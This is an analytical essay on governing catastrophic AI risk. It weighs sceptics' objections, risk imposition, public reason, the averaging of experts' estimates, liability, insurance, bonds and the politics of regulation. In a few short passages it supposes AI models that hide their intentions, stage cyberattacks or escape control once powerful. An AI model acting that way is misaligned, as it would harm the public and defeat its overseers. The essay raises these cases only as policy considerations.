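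Other sceptics doubt that AI will soon transform its own development. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises the dispute. Ramez Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of AI research, and that further progress will require exponentially more computing power and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. METR, by contrast, guessed that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though much of the data behind its report is not public.

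The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that AI will exceed human intelligence at some point if this continues. Both could be right, since a system might surpass every biologist and still have to wait months for an experiment's result.

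Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. At the time, they thought the field was nowhere near it. In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research its models were doing. Narayanan replied that delegating tasks to AI is a long way from automating the whole process, because people still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He thinks relying on people for this work helps them stay in control. He suggests that a process that ran without them would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses.

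### The policy sceptics prefer

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote what they call resilience, which is society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents from any source. Hospitals and power companies, for example, would use AI to find flaws in their own systems, and suppliers of synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully. Developers would have to disclose more about powerful systems and report incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers. These measures would be useful even if the sceptics turned out to be wrong about AI.

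They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting the number of people who can get powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning the release of model weights. They expect such limits to buy only a few months, because competitors catch up quickly, and to concentrate power in the companies that hold licences. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, gives three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

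- it restricts people because of harm that officials anticipate but have not seen;
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary testing before release fairly low on this scale.

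The second mark fits a developer whose customer uses a model to commit a crime, but it fits less well when the developer's own agents attack another company and no criminal is involved. Later in the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe AI companies as the ones that create these risks.

They also see it as an advantage of resilience that it imposes no costs on AI companies. But securing every school, hospital and power grid would be expensive, and taxpayers would pay for much of it, including those who think the danger is imaginary. In Stabell and Steel's terms, this moves the cost from the risk initiators to the beneficiaries of the precaution. Even taxpayers who doubt the risk would benefit, since better security also stops human hackers, but some would still be paying for a precaution they did not want.

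### Exposing other people to danger

The AI company's models may endanger people who never agreed to the risk, so the law does more than interfere in the company's private business. Exposing other people to a chance of harm is called risk imposition. The philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that it affects people even if they come to no harm, because it takes away safe options they would otherwise have had. If someone buries a mine in a field that villagers cross on their way to market, a villager who crosses unharmed has still lost the option of a safe walk. On this view, the company owes the public a justification for the risk, just as the government owes the company one for the law.

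But it would be absurd to ban everything that puts others at risk, because nobody could then drive, light a stove in a block of flats or go to work with a cold. Sven Ove Hansson, who devised the example of the dying lake, starts from a right against such exposure. He argues in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) that others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone gains from the roads, and the system includes brakes, licences and speed limits. A driver who is sure he can handle 100 miles an hour still has to obey the limit, because other people will suffer if he is wrong.

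AI meets Hansson's standard only in part. A cancer patient cured with AI's help gains far more than enough to offset a small added danger, but a farmer who never uses AI may face the same danger and gain almost nothing. If developers had to test their models and governments spread the benefits more widely, the arrangement would be more like the one for roads.

The evidence should decide whether a sceptical developer exposes others to danger, even if she is confident that there is none. A drunk driver's confidence doesn't make him safe, and decades of crashes show the danger he poses. The evidence that AI cyberattacks are a risk includes a real break-in and OpenAI's tests of Astra. The evidence for a risk of human extinction is much thinner, so the argument that developers impose a risk on others justifies a smaller burden for that risk, unless the size of the possible loss makes up for the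 weaker evidence.

### Why doing nothing also takes a side

The government protects the developer even when it requires no precautions. If a frightened neighbour broke into a data centre and switched it off, the police would arrest him, even if he sincerely believed that the training run would kill his children. A sceptic may think that the government should stay out of it when the evidence is thin, but with or without a strict rule, some people bear a burden because of a belief they reject. A strict rule makes sceptics lose money, while the lack of one leaves believers living with a danger that the police will stop them from shutting down themselves.

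In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people disagree about the risk, but they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. They therefore discuss why forecasters might overestimate the danger but not why they might underestimate it. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader commented under the essay that policies should then also do some good if the risk is high. That seems fair, because a government that guards against only one kind of mistake is likely to make the other.

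The argument from neutrality is limited because it applies to any alleged danger. Someone who thinks radio masts will destroy humanity also has to live with other people's disbelief, yet the government has no duty to take down the masts. The argument shows that having no rule isn't automatically fair, but a government still has to choose which belief to act on.

### What the losers of a vote owe the winners

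Democracies usually settle this kind of question by voting. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that people need common policies even though they disagree about what is right, and that a majority vote respects each of them by giving every opinion the same weight. Thomas Christiano adds in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that someone who disobeys such a law puts their own judgement above that of fellow citizens who had an equal say. The developer may therefore think the testing law is foolish and campaign to repeal it, but she should obey it in the meantime.

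People who believe the risk is real can also lose these decisions. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, some people thought it might have prevented a catastrophe. They had to accept the veto and try again.

Christiano thinks a majority loses its authority if it denies some citizens their standing as equals, for instance by taking away their vote or their basic liberties. Paying for a $5 million test does not come close to that, but a ban on publishing AI research might. The argument also assumes that those who were outvoted had a real chance to be heard. This is why Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to emergency powers is strong: an executive order can bind sceptics who never had the chance to argue their case in a legislature.

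National elections leave out most of the people whom AI affects. An American developer who doubts the risk can vote for a Congress that would repeal the law, but a nurse in Lagos cannot, even though a model from California might attack her hospital or help to treat her patients. American democracy is therefore a stronger justification for binding the developer than for exposing the nurse to danger or making her wait for a treatment.

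### Reasons that everyone could accept

Some philosophers think that a majority must justify its decision to the minority as well as win the vote. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that citizens should settle the most basic political questions on grounds that others could reasonably accept. They could appeal to common sense and uncontroversial science, but not to a religious doctrine alone. This idea, called public reason, explains what is wrong with the tax for earthquake prayers. Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to AI, writing that the state "should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people ...".

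The belief that there is a 1% chance of extinction seems to be of this sort. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, few participants changed their minds after months of debate, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. When informed people still disagree so much after months of debate, it is hard to call either side unreasonable.

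Rawls applied his standard mainly to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. He thought many ordinary laws, including pollution controls and much tax legislation, did not raise such questions. A required test for AI models is much like a pollution control, so Rawls's strict standard probably permits it. A law that restricted what researchers could publish would be harder to defend, because it would affect freedom of speech.

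Gerald Gaus set a more demanding test in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). Every member of the public must have enough reason, given their own values and beliefs, to accept a rule. The rule fails if anyone would reasonably prefer to have no rule. A sceptic who values the $2 billion precaution from the earlier example at only $100 million would prefer no rule, but would accept one that achieved the same for $50 million. Gaus's test therefore lets sceptics limit how much a precaution can cost, and anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero would refuse to pay anything.

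People who believe in the risk could object that they never accepted an arrangement that lets developers endanger them. Gaus presumes in favour of liberty, so those who want to restrict others must justify doing so. But this presumption helps developers only if the liberties Gaus had in mind include endangering other people.

Governments could do little if every reasonable person could veto any law. Reasonable economists reject the theories behind some interest-rate decisions, and some reasonable doctors think drug regulators are too strict. Even the transparency rules that Narayanan and Kapoor support would be blocked if a developer reasonably thought them useless. They could answer that a light burden needs less justification than a heavy one. That is sensible, but it would replace their ban on controversial justifications with a sliding scale.

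The evidence behind a probability can often serve as a public reason even when the probability itself cannot. A sceptic can examine the Hugging Face break-in, and independent researchers can repeat tests of whether a model attacks computer systems. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly is a personal judgement, so nobody can check it in this way. A law that requires stronger security for models that can carry out serious cyberattacks is therefore easier to justify to the sceptic than a law that limits training because of his estimate.

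People who want much stronger measures fear that this kind of evidence will come too late. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports that Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, thinks Congress has "maybe a year" to act. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Both could make their case without Hinton's estimate by pointing out that no developer has shown it could control a system far more capable than people.

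Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would burden even people who think superintelligence is impossible. The ban itself would forbid only something they think will never exist, but officials would have to monitor or license a good deal of ordinary research to make sure nobody was getting close. This is the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor most want to avoid.

### Combining two estimates

Lawmakers who use probabilities need a way to combine conflicting estimates, and the method they choose can decide the policy. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at 0.01%, and a $2 billion precaution breaks even at 0.2%. The precaution is worth buying if lawmakers use the arithmetic mean of the two estimates (about 0.5%), but not if they use the geometric mean (0.1%).

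The arithmetic mean of the two experts' estimates is (1% + 0.01%) / 2, or about 0.5%, which is high enough to make the precaution worth its cost. The geometric mean is the square root of 1% × 0.01%, or 0.1%, which is too low to justify it. The experts' estimates and the officials' evidence are the same in both cases.

The arithmetic mean is right if officials think that one of the two experts is correct but have no idea which. The precaution is then equally likely to be worth $10 billion or $0.1 billion a year, for an average of $5.05 billion. Almost all of this average comes from the possibility that the more worried expert is right. The possibility that the less worried expert is right cannot offset it, because the precaution can waste at most the $2 billion it costs.

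This method's weakness is that one alarmist can outweigh everybody else. If 99 experts said 0.01% and one said 50%, the arithmetic mean would be 0.51%, well above the break-even point, while the geometric mean would be about 0.011%. Using the geometric mean makes sense if people tend to misjudge small probabilities by multiples, so that one expert guesses ten times too high and another ten times too low. In the original example, it would be 0.1%, a factor of ten from each expert's estimate. But the geometric mean lets an extreme sceptic outweigh everybody else, because if one expert in a hundred said zero, the result would be zero whatever the others thought.

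Forecasters who favour the geometric method usually apply it to odds, which hardly changes the answer when probabilities are this small. Using odds has the technical advantage that officials get the same answer whether they average the experts' estimates before or after revising them for new evidence. Suppose both experts learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The geometric mean of odds is about 1% in either order, while the arithmetic mean is 4.6% if the experts revise first and 4.8% if officials average first. Defenders of the arithmetic mean can remove this discrepancy by giving more weight to the expert whose estimate better predicted the new evidence.

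The same disagreement appears in writing about AI risk. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but warned that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant considered the geometric mean of odds a sound default but saw a reasonable argument for the simple mean.

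The arithmetic mean seems the better choice for the dispute between believers and sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the two sides as separate worldviews that people cannot easily mix, and say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. In that case, 0.1% is a compromise that neither worldview supports. Officials do not have to weight the experts equally. With the arithmetic mean, the precaution passes if the more worried expert gets at least 19% of the weight, so someone who thought the sceptic four times as likely to be right would still just barely support it.

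Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the exercise, because an average of guesses is still a guess and the forecasters may share biases. But officials who turn down the precaution because of its cost are acting as if the chance were below 0.2%, whether or not they write down a number.

### Financial interests on both sides

The weight an expert's opinion deserves depends partly on what they stand to gain. A developer that denies the risk may be trying to avoid paying for precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some opponents of SB 1047 were self-interested companies, but say others were scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority.

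People who believe the risk is real have interests too. A company that warns of very powerful AI is also advertising its product, and it may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or lobby for mild ones. thezvi reports in *AI #191* that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress was similar to another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. People without shares in an AI company can still have careers and reputations that depend on whether the risk is real. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that giving a high probability of doom has become a sign of commitment among AI safety researchers. They have a stake as sceptics, since they are turning their own essay into a book.

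People's stake in a conclusion is a reason to discount what they ask others to take on trust, but not to ignore arguments or tests that others can check. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer would call its model safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were dangerous. If the developer calls the model safe, an official who started with even odds should become only 54% confident that it is. If an independent tester would call a safe model safe 95% of the time and a dangerous one safe only 10% of the time, the same verdict from the tester should make the official 90% confident. The developer's word would be much stronger evidence if it admitted that the model was dangerous, and the official should then be 80% confident that it was.

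Real admissions are harder to interpret. In November 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI that improved itself without constraints. His employer, Zuckerberg, had rejected calls for an industry-wide slowdown, so the warning deserves more attention than a denial would have. But Wang also announced that superintelligence was arriving, which investors might like to hear. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after warning that AI could kill everyone, and thezvi's *AI #195* reports that he has pledged to give away his equity. The pledge makes his sincerity easier to believe, but his forecast could still be wrong.

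Neither side can be dismissed just by questioning its motives. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, thinks it would be wrong to call people who expect superintelligence soon charlatans, since they include pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records. The sceptics include university researchers who have published their reasoning in detail and acknowledged what would make them more likely to be wrong.

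### Binding oneself and binding others

Amodei's contrast between restraining oneself and binding sceptics is strongest when a precaution protects only the person who pays for it. A motorcyclist who doubts that helmets work can complain that a helmet law only protects him from himself. If he doubts that he needs brakes, his complaint is much weaker, because pedestrians will suffer if he is wrong. Most precautions against AI catastrophe are more like brakes, because they also protect people who don't pay for them.

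When other people bear the risk, a developer's doubt does not entitle it to decide alone. Amodei's distinction still affects how much each side should pay. A company may act on its leader's hunch and drop the precaution if the hunch proves wrong. A government's rules bind every company, so its mistakes affect more of them, and it owes those it binds reasons they can examine. If Amodei believes there is a 25% chance of disaster, Anthropic may have a duty to give up far more than the law should take from a developer who thinks that figure absurd. The law can still make that developer pay for precautions against dangers that outsiders have verified, such as a model's ability to break into other people's computers.

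## Could liability or insurance replace rules?

A government could avoid deciding whose estimate of the danger is right by letting each developer choose its own precautions and making it pay for any harm it causes. Under this liability system, the sceptical head of the AI company could release her model without running the $5 million test. She would pay nothing if the model turned out to be as harmless as she thinks, but anyone it harmed could sue.

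Suppose a model might carry out a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage, and a $20 million safeguard would halve the chance of this. If developers are liable for the damage, one that puts the chance at 1% expects the safeguard to save it $50 million, so it buys the safeguard. One that puts the chance at 0.01% expects to save $0.5 million, so it does not. Neither has to convince the other or the government, and the sceptical developer does not have to pay for a precaution based on somebody else's belief.

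Liability comes in two main forms. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the courts think it should have.

### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits everyday accidents, while serious dangers to health or the environment also need direct regulation. A man felling a tree in his garden, for example, knows far more than any official about whether it might hit his neighbour's garage. He can probably pay for the damage, and the neighbour will know whom to sue.

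An AI developer knows more about its models than an official does, because it trained and tested them. It may know less about how well hospitals protect their computers, or what foreign intelligence services are planning. The effect of liability also depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), regulation works better than liability when companies underestimate the harm badly enough. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects this in AI, because the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. If so, liability will have the least effect on the companies that most need to take more care.

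Ability to pay is a bigger problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a possible $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. For the same reason, a developer worth $500 billion would not take the $2 billion precaution until the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe reached 4% a year. For a developer worth $1 trillion, the threshold would be 2% ($2 billion divided by a tenth of $1 trillion), still ten times the 0.2% at which the precaution is worthwhile for society. Only a company worth at least $10 trillion would have the right incentive. These figures also assume that victims could collect the company's full market value, but that value depends on expected profits, which would probably collapse after a catastrophe.

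Shavell found that this problem is less severe under a negligence rule. Suppose the courts would hold the developer negligent if it skipped the $2 billion precaution. Taking the precaution would then remove its liability entirely, instead of reducing its expected payment by a tenth. If the developer could survive the disaster apart from this liability, its break-even probability would fall from 4% to 0.4% ($2 billion divided by $500 billion).

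Under negligence liability, a developer would have to predict which precautions the courts would require, and the courts could not decide this sensibly without judging the disputed probability of catastrophe themselves. Negligence would then work much like a binding rule that nobody had written down in advance. Negligence also gives a careful company no reason to run fewer dangerous projects, because the company owes nothing for accidents that happen despite proper care.

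Some victims would never sue. Investigators might trace an attack to an AI agent without finding out which company built the model, especially if someone had downloaded it and removed its safeguards. The harm might also appear years later, or be spread across millions of people who each lose too little to justify a lawsuit. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) explains that courts can correct for this by raising damages. If victims hold a developer liable only one time in four, the court should award four times the harm. Raising damages does not help if the developer cannot pay for even the actual harm.

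After the worst catastrophe, there might be no courts, no company to sue and nobody left to bring a case. Even after a smaller one, a court could compensate the families of the dead but not the dead themselves.

The best argument for liability is that it can cost less to administer. A regulator has to pay inspectors every year, while courts have nothing to do until someone is hurt. If the sceptics are right about AI, courts will never have to handle a catastrophe. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive.

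Governments can also use liability and regulation together. In an example from his 1983 paper, Shavell considers companies that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, where the regulator does not know which are more dangerous. If each company has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, liability works better than a uniform rule. Using both works better still, and the rule can require $70 of care instead of $86 because the threat of lawsuits makes most companies do more than the minimum. If each company has $60,000 and victims sue only half the time, the rule should require $86 of care, and adding liability brings no benefit.

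### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law Center, has made the most ambitious attempt to fix these problems for AI by proposing strict liability for frontier developers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares them to people who use dynamite or keep a pet tiger, who must pay for injuries even if they were careful. Victims would not have to prove that the developer should have taken a particular precaution, which would be hard if nobody yet knew how to prevent the fault.

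Strict liability would not make a bankrupt company pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes charging developers in advance for catastrophes that could not be compensated afterward. When an AI system causes a smaller accident, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $50 million accident of a similar kind. If the developer knows that a court would add $100 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, its expected punitive damages are 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. This gives it the same incentive to prevent the catastrophe as it would have if it could pay for the full damage.

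The method works only if near misses are fairly common. If the smaller accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $1 trillion, which a developer worth $500 billion could not pay. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that some AI failures give a warning, but a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape control might give none.

The court would also have to choose a probability. If a jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would fall from $100 billion to $1 billion. The sceptical developer would still object to being charged for a belief she rejects, though by a jury instead of a legislature. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or think the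 proposals politically unrealistic.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation. In the example, they would be 2,000 times the compensation.

Weil also concedes that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, a company might block the simple break-ins that lead to lawsuits while doing nothing about a model that hides its intentions. He would allow punitive damages only where the most cost-effective ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. The condition is sensible, but a court would need to understand the technology well enough to apply it.

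### Compulsory insurance and bonds

Drivers in most American states must buy liability insurance, partly because many could not pay for a serious crash. A government could require the same of AI developers. Weil's current proposal includes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Trout would make developers insure against accidents that cause a catastrophe or easily could have.

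Compulsory insurance makes even the confident sceptic pay a premium now. For $200 billion of cover, an insurer that put the yearly chance of a claim at 0.1% would charge at least $200 million a year, and one that put it at 1% would charge at least $2 billion. Her premium still depends on someone else's estimate, but the insurer will lose money if that estimate is too low.

Shavell showed that requiring companies to buy liability insurance can backfire. A company will take the right amount of care if insurers can see how careful it is and set its premium accordingly, but otherwise it may take less care than it would without insurance. In his example, an electricity company worth $200 million must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Without the policy, the company might train its operators well to protect its own $200 million, but once insured it may save money on training if the insurer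 would never notice. AI insurers could test models before setting a premium, but they would find it harder to check whether staff had ignored a warning.

Trout expects insurers to monitor developers closely because they would have few past accidents to base premiums on. He also proposes a limit on liability and suggests that raising it far above $200 billion would mostly lead developers to do less rather than take more care. With a limit of that size, premiums would be too low to justify expensive precautions. For example, if the $2 billion precaution cut a 1% risk by a tenth, it would lower expected claims on a $200 billion policy by only $200 million.

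An assurance bond goes further by making the company hand over money before anything goes wrong. Costanza and Perrings proposed this for activities that might damage the environment in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*. A company would deposit enough to cover the worst damage regulators thought plausible. It would get the money back, with interest, as it showed that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than regulators had feared. If damage did occur, the government would use the bond to repair it and compensate victims.

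This gives the company a reason to find out how dangerous its activity is. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, argued that companies otherwise have little incentive to look for hidden dangers in new activities. The risk initiator bears the burden of uncertainty, as under Risk-Initiator Pays, and a company that is right to doubt the danger eventually gets its deposit back.

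A developer that posts a bond bears a cost even if no harm ever occurs. If it deposits $50 billion that earns 4% a year but costs 8% to raise, the bond costs it $2 billion a year. No company could deposit $10 trillion. Officials would also have to decide when the danger had passed, which could take a long time if thieves had copied the model's weights.

Bonds have often been too small or expired too soon. American developers who destroy a wetland may have to create a new one and provide a financial guarantee that it will work. UC Davis School of Law (2023) reports that these guarantees generally last only five to ten years, which is too short to tell whether the new wetland has succeeded. Guarantees for cleaning up mines often fall short of the actual cost. Even so, James Boyd reviewed American rules requiring such guarantees and found that on the whole they significantly improved deterrence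 and cost recovery.

### Who pays above a liability cap

Nuclear power is the main precedent for insuring a possible catastrophe. In the 1950s American utilities were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited how much anyone would have to pay after an accident. The act required reactor operators to buy between $50 million and $65 million of private insurance, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). The government would pay up to another $500 million.

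A government study published the same year estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers, whose cover was limited to $60 million, would have paid less than 1% of this and taxpayers about 7%. The victims would have borne the other 92%, or $6.4 billion, unless Congress later voted to help them. The cap moved most of the cost of such an accident from the companies that ran the reactors to the people who lived near them.

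Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool that every reactor owner must pay into after a serious accident at any plant. This raised the limit and gave owners a reason to watch one another. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the present cap as the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims and taxpayers still bear the risk of losses above the cap. No accident at an American power reactor has yet used up the private insurance, so the public has not had to cover such losses.

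The regime has probably made reactors safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers work hard to price the risk at each site, though policy limits protect them from the largest losses. Trout describes how the insurers' engineers inspect plants and advise operators. The industry also set up its own safety body, which once helped to remove a utility's senior executives by telling the utility's board and the federal regulator that the executives had ignored warnings.

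All of this happens alongside strict government regulation, so nuclear power is poor evidence that insurance could replace rules. AI would also be harder to insure. A reactor stays in one place and its insurers know how it can fail, while people can copy a model and use it for purposes its developer never considered. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes even about what counts as an "AI incident".

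### Liability and insurance in late 2026

American law on AI catastrophes has changed little, and there is no federal liability law for them. In a summary of his proposal, Weil says current law falls short because victims must prove negligence and can rarely win large punitive damages. In November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for AI liability rules as well as mandatory incident reporting and a government power to stop dangerous releases (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

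The European Union's new product liability rules go somewhat further. They treat software as a product, so people injured by defective AI need not prove negligence, and they are due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. But a producer can generally still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

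AI developers already face lawsuits over copyright and over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicides and murders. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Specialist insurers estimate the largest AI companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The reinsurer Munich Re offers at most $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Trout's $200 billion limit is 4,000 times that. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that it does not exist.

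Anthropic also warned investors in its share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the warning.

Insurers are also withdrawing from the smaller risks of companies that only use AI. In 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from the use of generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of the year. In *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*,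 Lucas (2026) reported that similar exclusions were spreading through professional liability policies in November. Some new policies written for AI exclude systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most advanced models.

The insurance broker Marsh called the exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere. The exclusions may be temporary, since insurers also excluded cyberattacks from ordinary policies before they developed a separate market for cyber insurance.

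Insurers avoid risks they cannot price, especially those that could produce thousands of claims at once, so their caution does not show that a catastrophe is likely. It does mean that developers could not comply with a law requiring them to buy catastrophe insurance today, because nobody sells it. Lawmakers could start by requiring the cover that exists, which would bring in outside inspectors but pay for very little of a catastrophe.

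Some people in the industry want the government to cover the rest. Taxpayers would then carry the largest losses, whatever they thought of the risk. The government could charge developers for this protection, but it would have to choose a probability to set the price.

### Which disagreements liability can settle

Liability can settle disagreements about harms that a developer could pay for and a court could trace, such as the $10 billion cyberattack. Each developer can choose its own precautions, and those that misjudge the danger will pay for the damage. Strict liability would make this easier because victims would not have to prove fault. Lawmakers could then require less in advance, as in Shavell's example, because developers would have their own reasons to do more than the rules require.

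If a sceptic's $500 billion company causes a $10 trillion catastrophe, she can lose at most the company, and other people bear the remaining $9.5 trillion. Punitive damages, compulsory insurance and bonds make her pay more of this in advance, but they require a jury, an insurer or an official to judge the danger for her. An insurer has a financial reason to judge it carefully, but only up to the amount it could pay before going bankrupt. Above that amount, lawmakers still have to choose between requiring precautions that the sceptic thinks are useless and leaving the public exposed to a loss that nobody can repay.

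## How much should expected opposition count?

Lawmakers who want to require a precaution must pass the law and keep it in force, and the people who would pay for it will often fight it. Amodei's January essay treated such opposition as a reason to begin with light rules. But opposition can be evidence that a rule is mistaken, a moral claim by those who would pay for it, or an obstacle to passing it, and each calls for a different response.

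Suppose a state bill would require the $5 million test, and three groups object. Engineers at a startup have tried a similar test and found that it flags harmless models as often as dangerous ones. A hospital complains that its patients will wait six weeks longer for a diagnostic tool. A large developer offers no new argument but promises to spend $50 million against any legislator who votes for the bill.

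The startup's objection is evidence that the test may be flawed. Legislators should check the results and repair or drop the test if the engineers are right, even if the startup has no political influence. The hospital is making a moral claim, which could be sound even if the test works perfectly. Legislators could answer it by giving the hospital supervised early access or compensation. The developer's threat gives legislators no reason to think the test is inaccurate or unfair. It is only an obstacle, though they may have to find allies, wait for a better moment, trade something away or accept a fight they could lose.

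Legislators go wrong when they confuse an opponent's power, evidence and moral claim. If they weaken the test because of the developer's threat and then call the weaker version better policy, they are treating power as evidence. If they ignore the startup because it has money at stake, they may require a useless test. Power is also a poor guide to who has the best moral claim. The Limón fishermen had a strong claim and seem to have received nothing.

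### Why the people who pay organise first

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot to lose often beats a large group that has more to gain in total. Suppose the $2 billion precaution falls equally on five developers. Each loses $400 million a year, so each can sensibly spend tens of millions on lobbyists to stop it. If the precaution is worth $10 billion a year to 340 million Americans, each of them gains about $29. Someone who gives up a Saturday to campaign for it hardly changes its chances, and gets the same protection if they don't campaign. So most people don't, although together they would gain five times what the developers would lose.

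In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. He thought a law with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits usually needs a political entrepreneur, who takes up the cause and rouses the public, often after a scandal or disaster. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s, and he could point to people who had died in crashes. Someone campaigning against an AI catastrophe has no victims to point to, only smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in.

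AI does not fit Olson's theory perfectly. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that bind its rivals, and some wealthy people care a great deal about the risk, so the supporters of regulation have money too. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, also impose concentrated costs on their neighbours, who have organised, as the theory would predict.

### Backlash against climate measures

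Researchers have measured backlash more carefully in climate policy than in AI. Leah Stokes's *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016) compared voting in parts of Ontario with and without wind turbines, after the provincial Liberal government had taken away local councils' power to block them. Because developers might have avoided hostile areas, Stokes also used wind strength, which nobody chooses, to predict where turbines would go. The Liberals lost between 4% and 10% of the vote within about three kilometres of the turbines, even though most people in Ontario supported climate policy.

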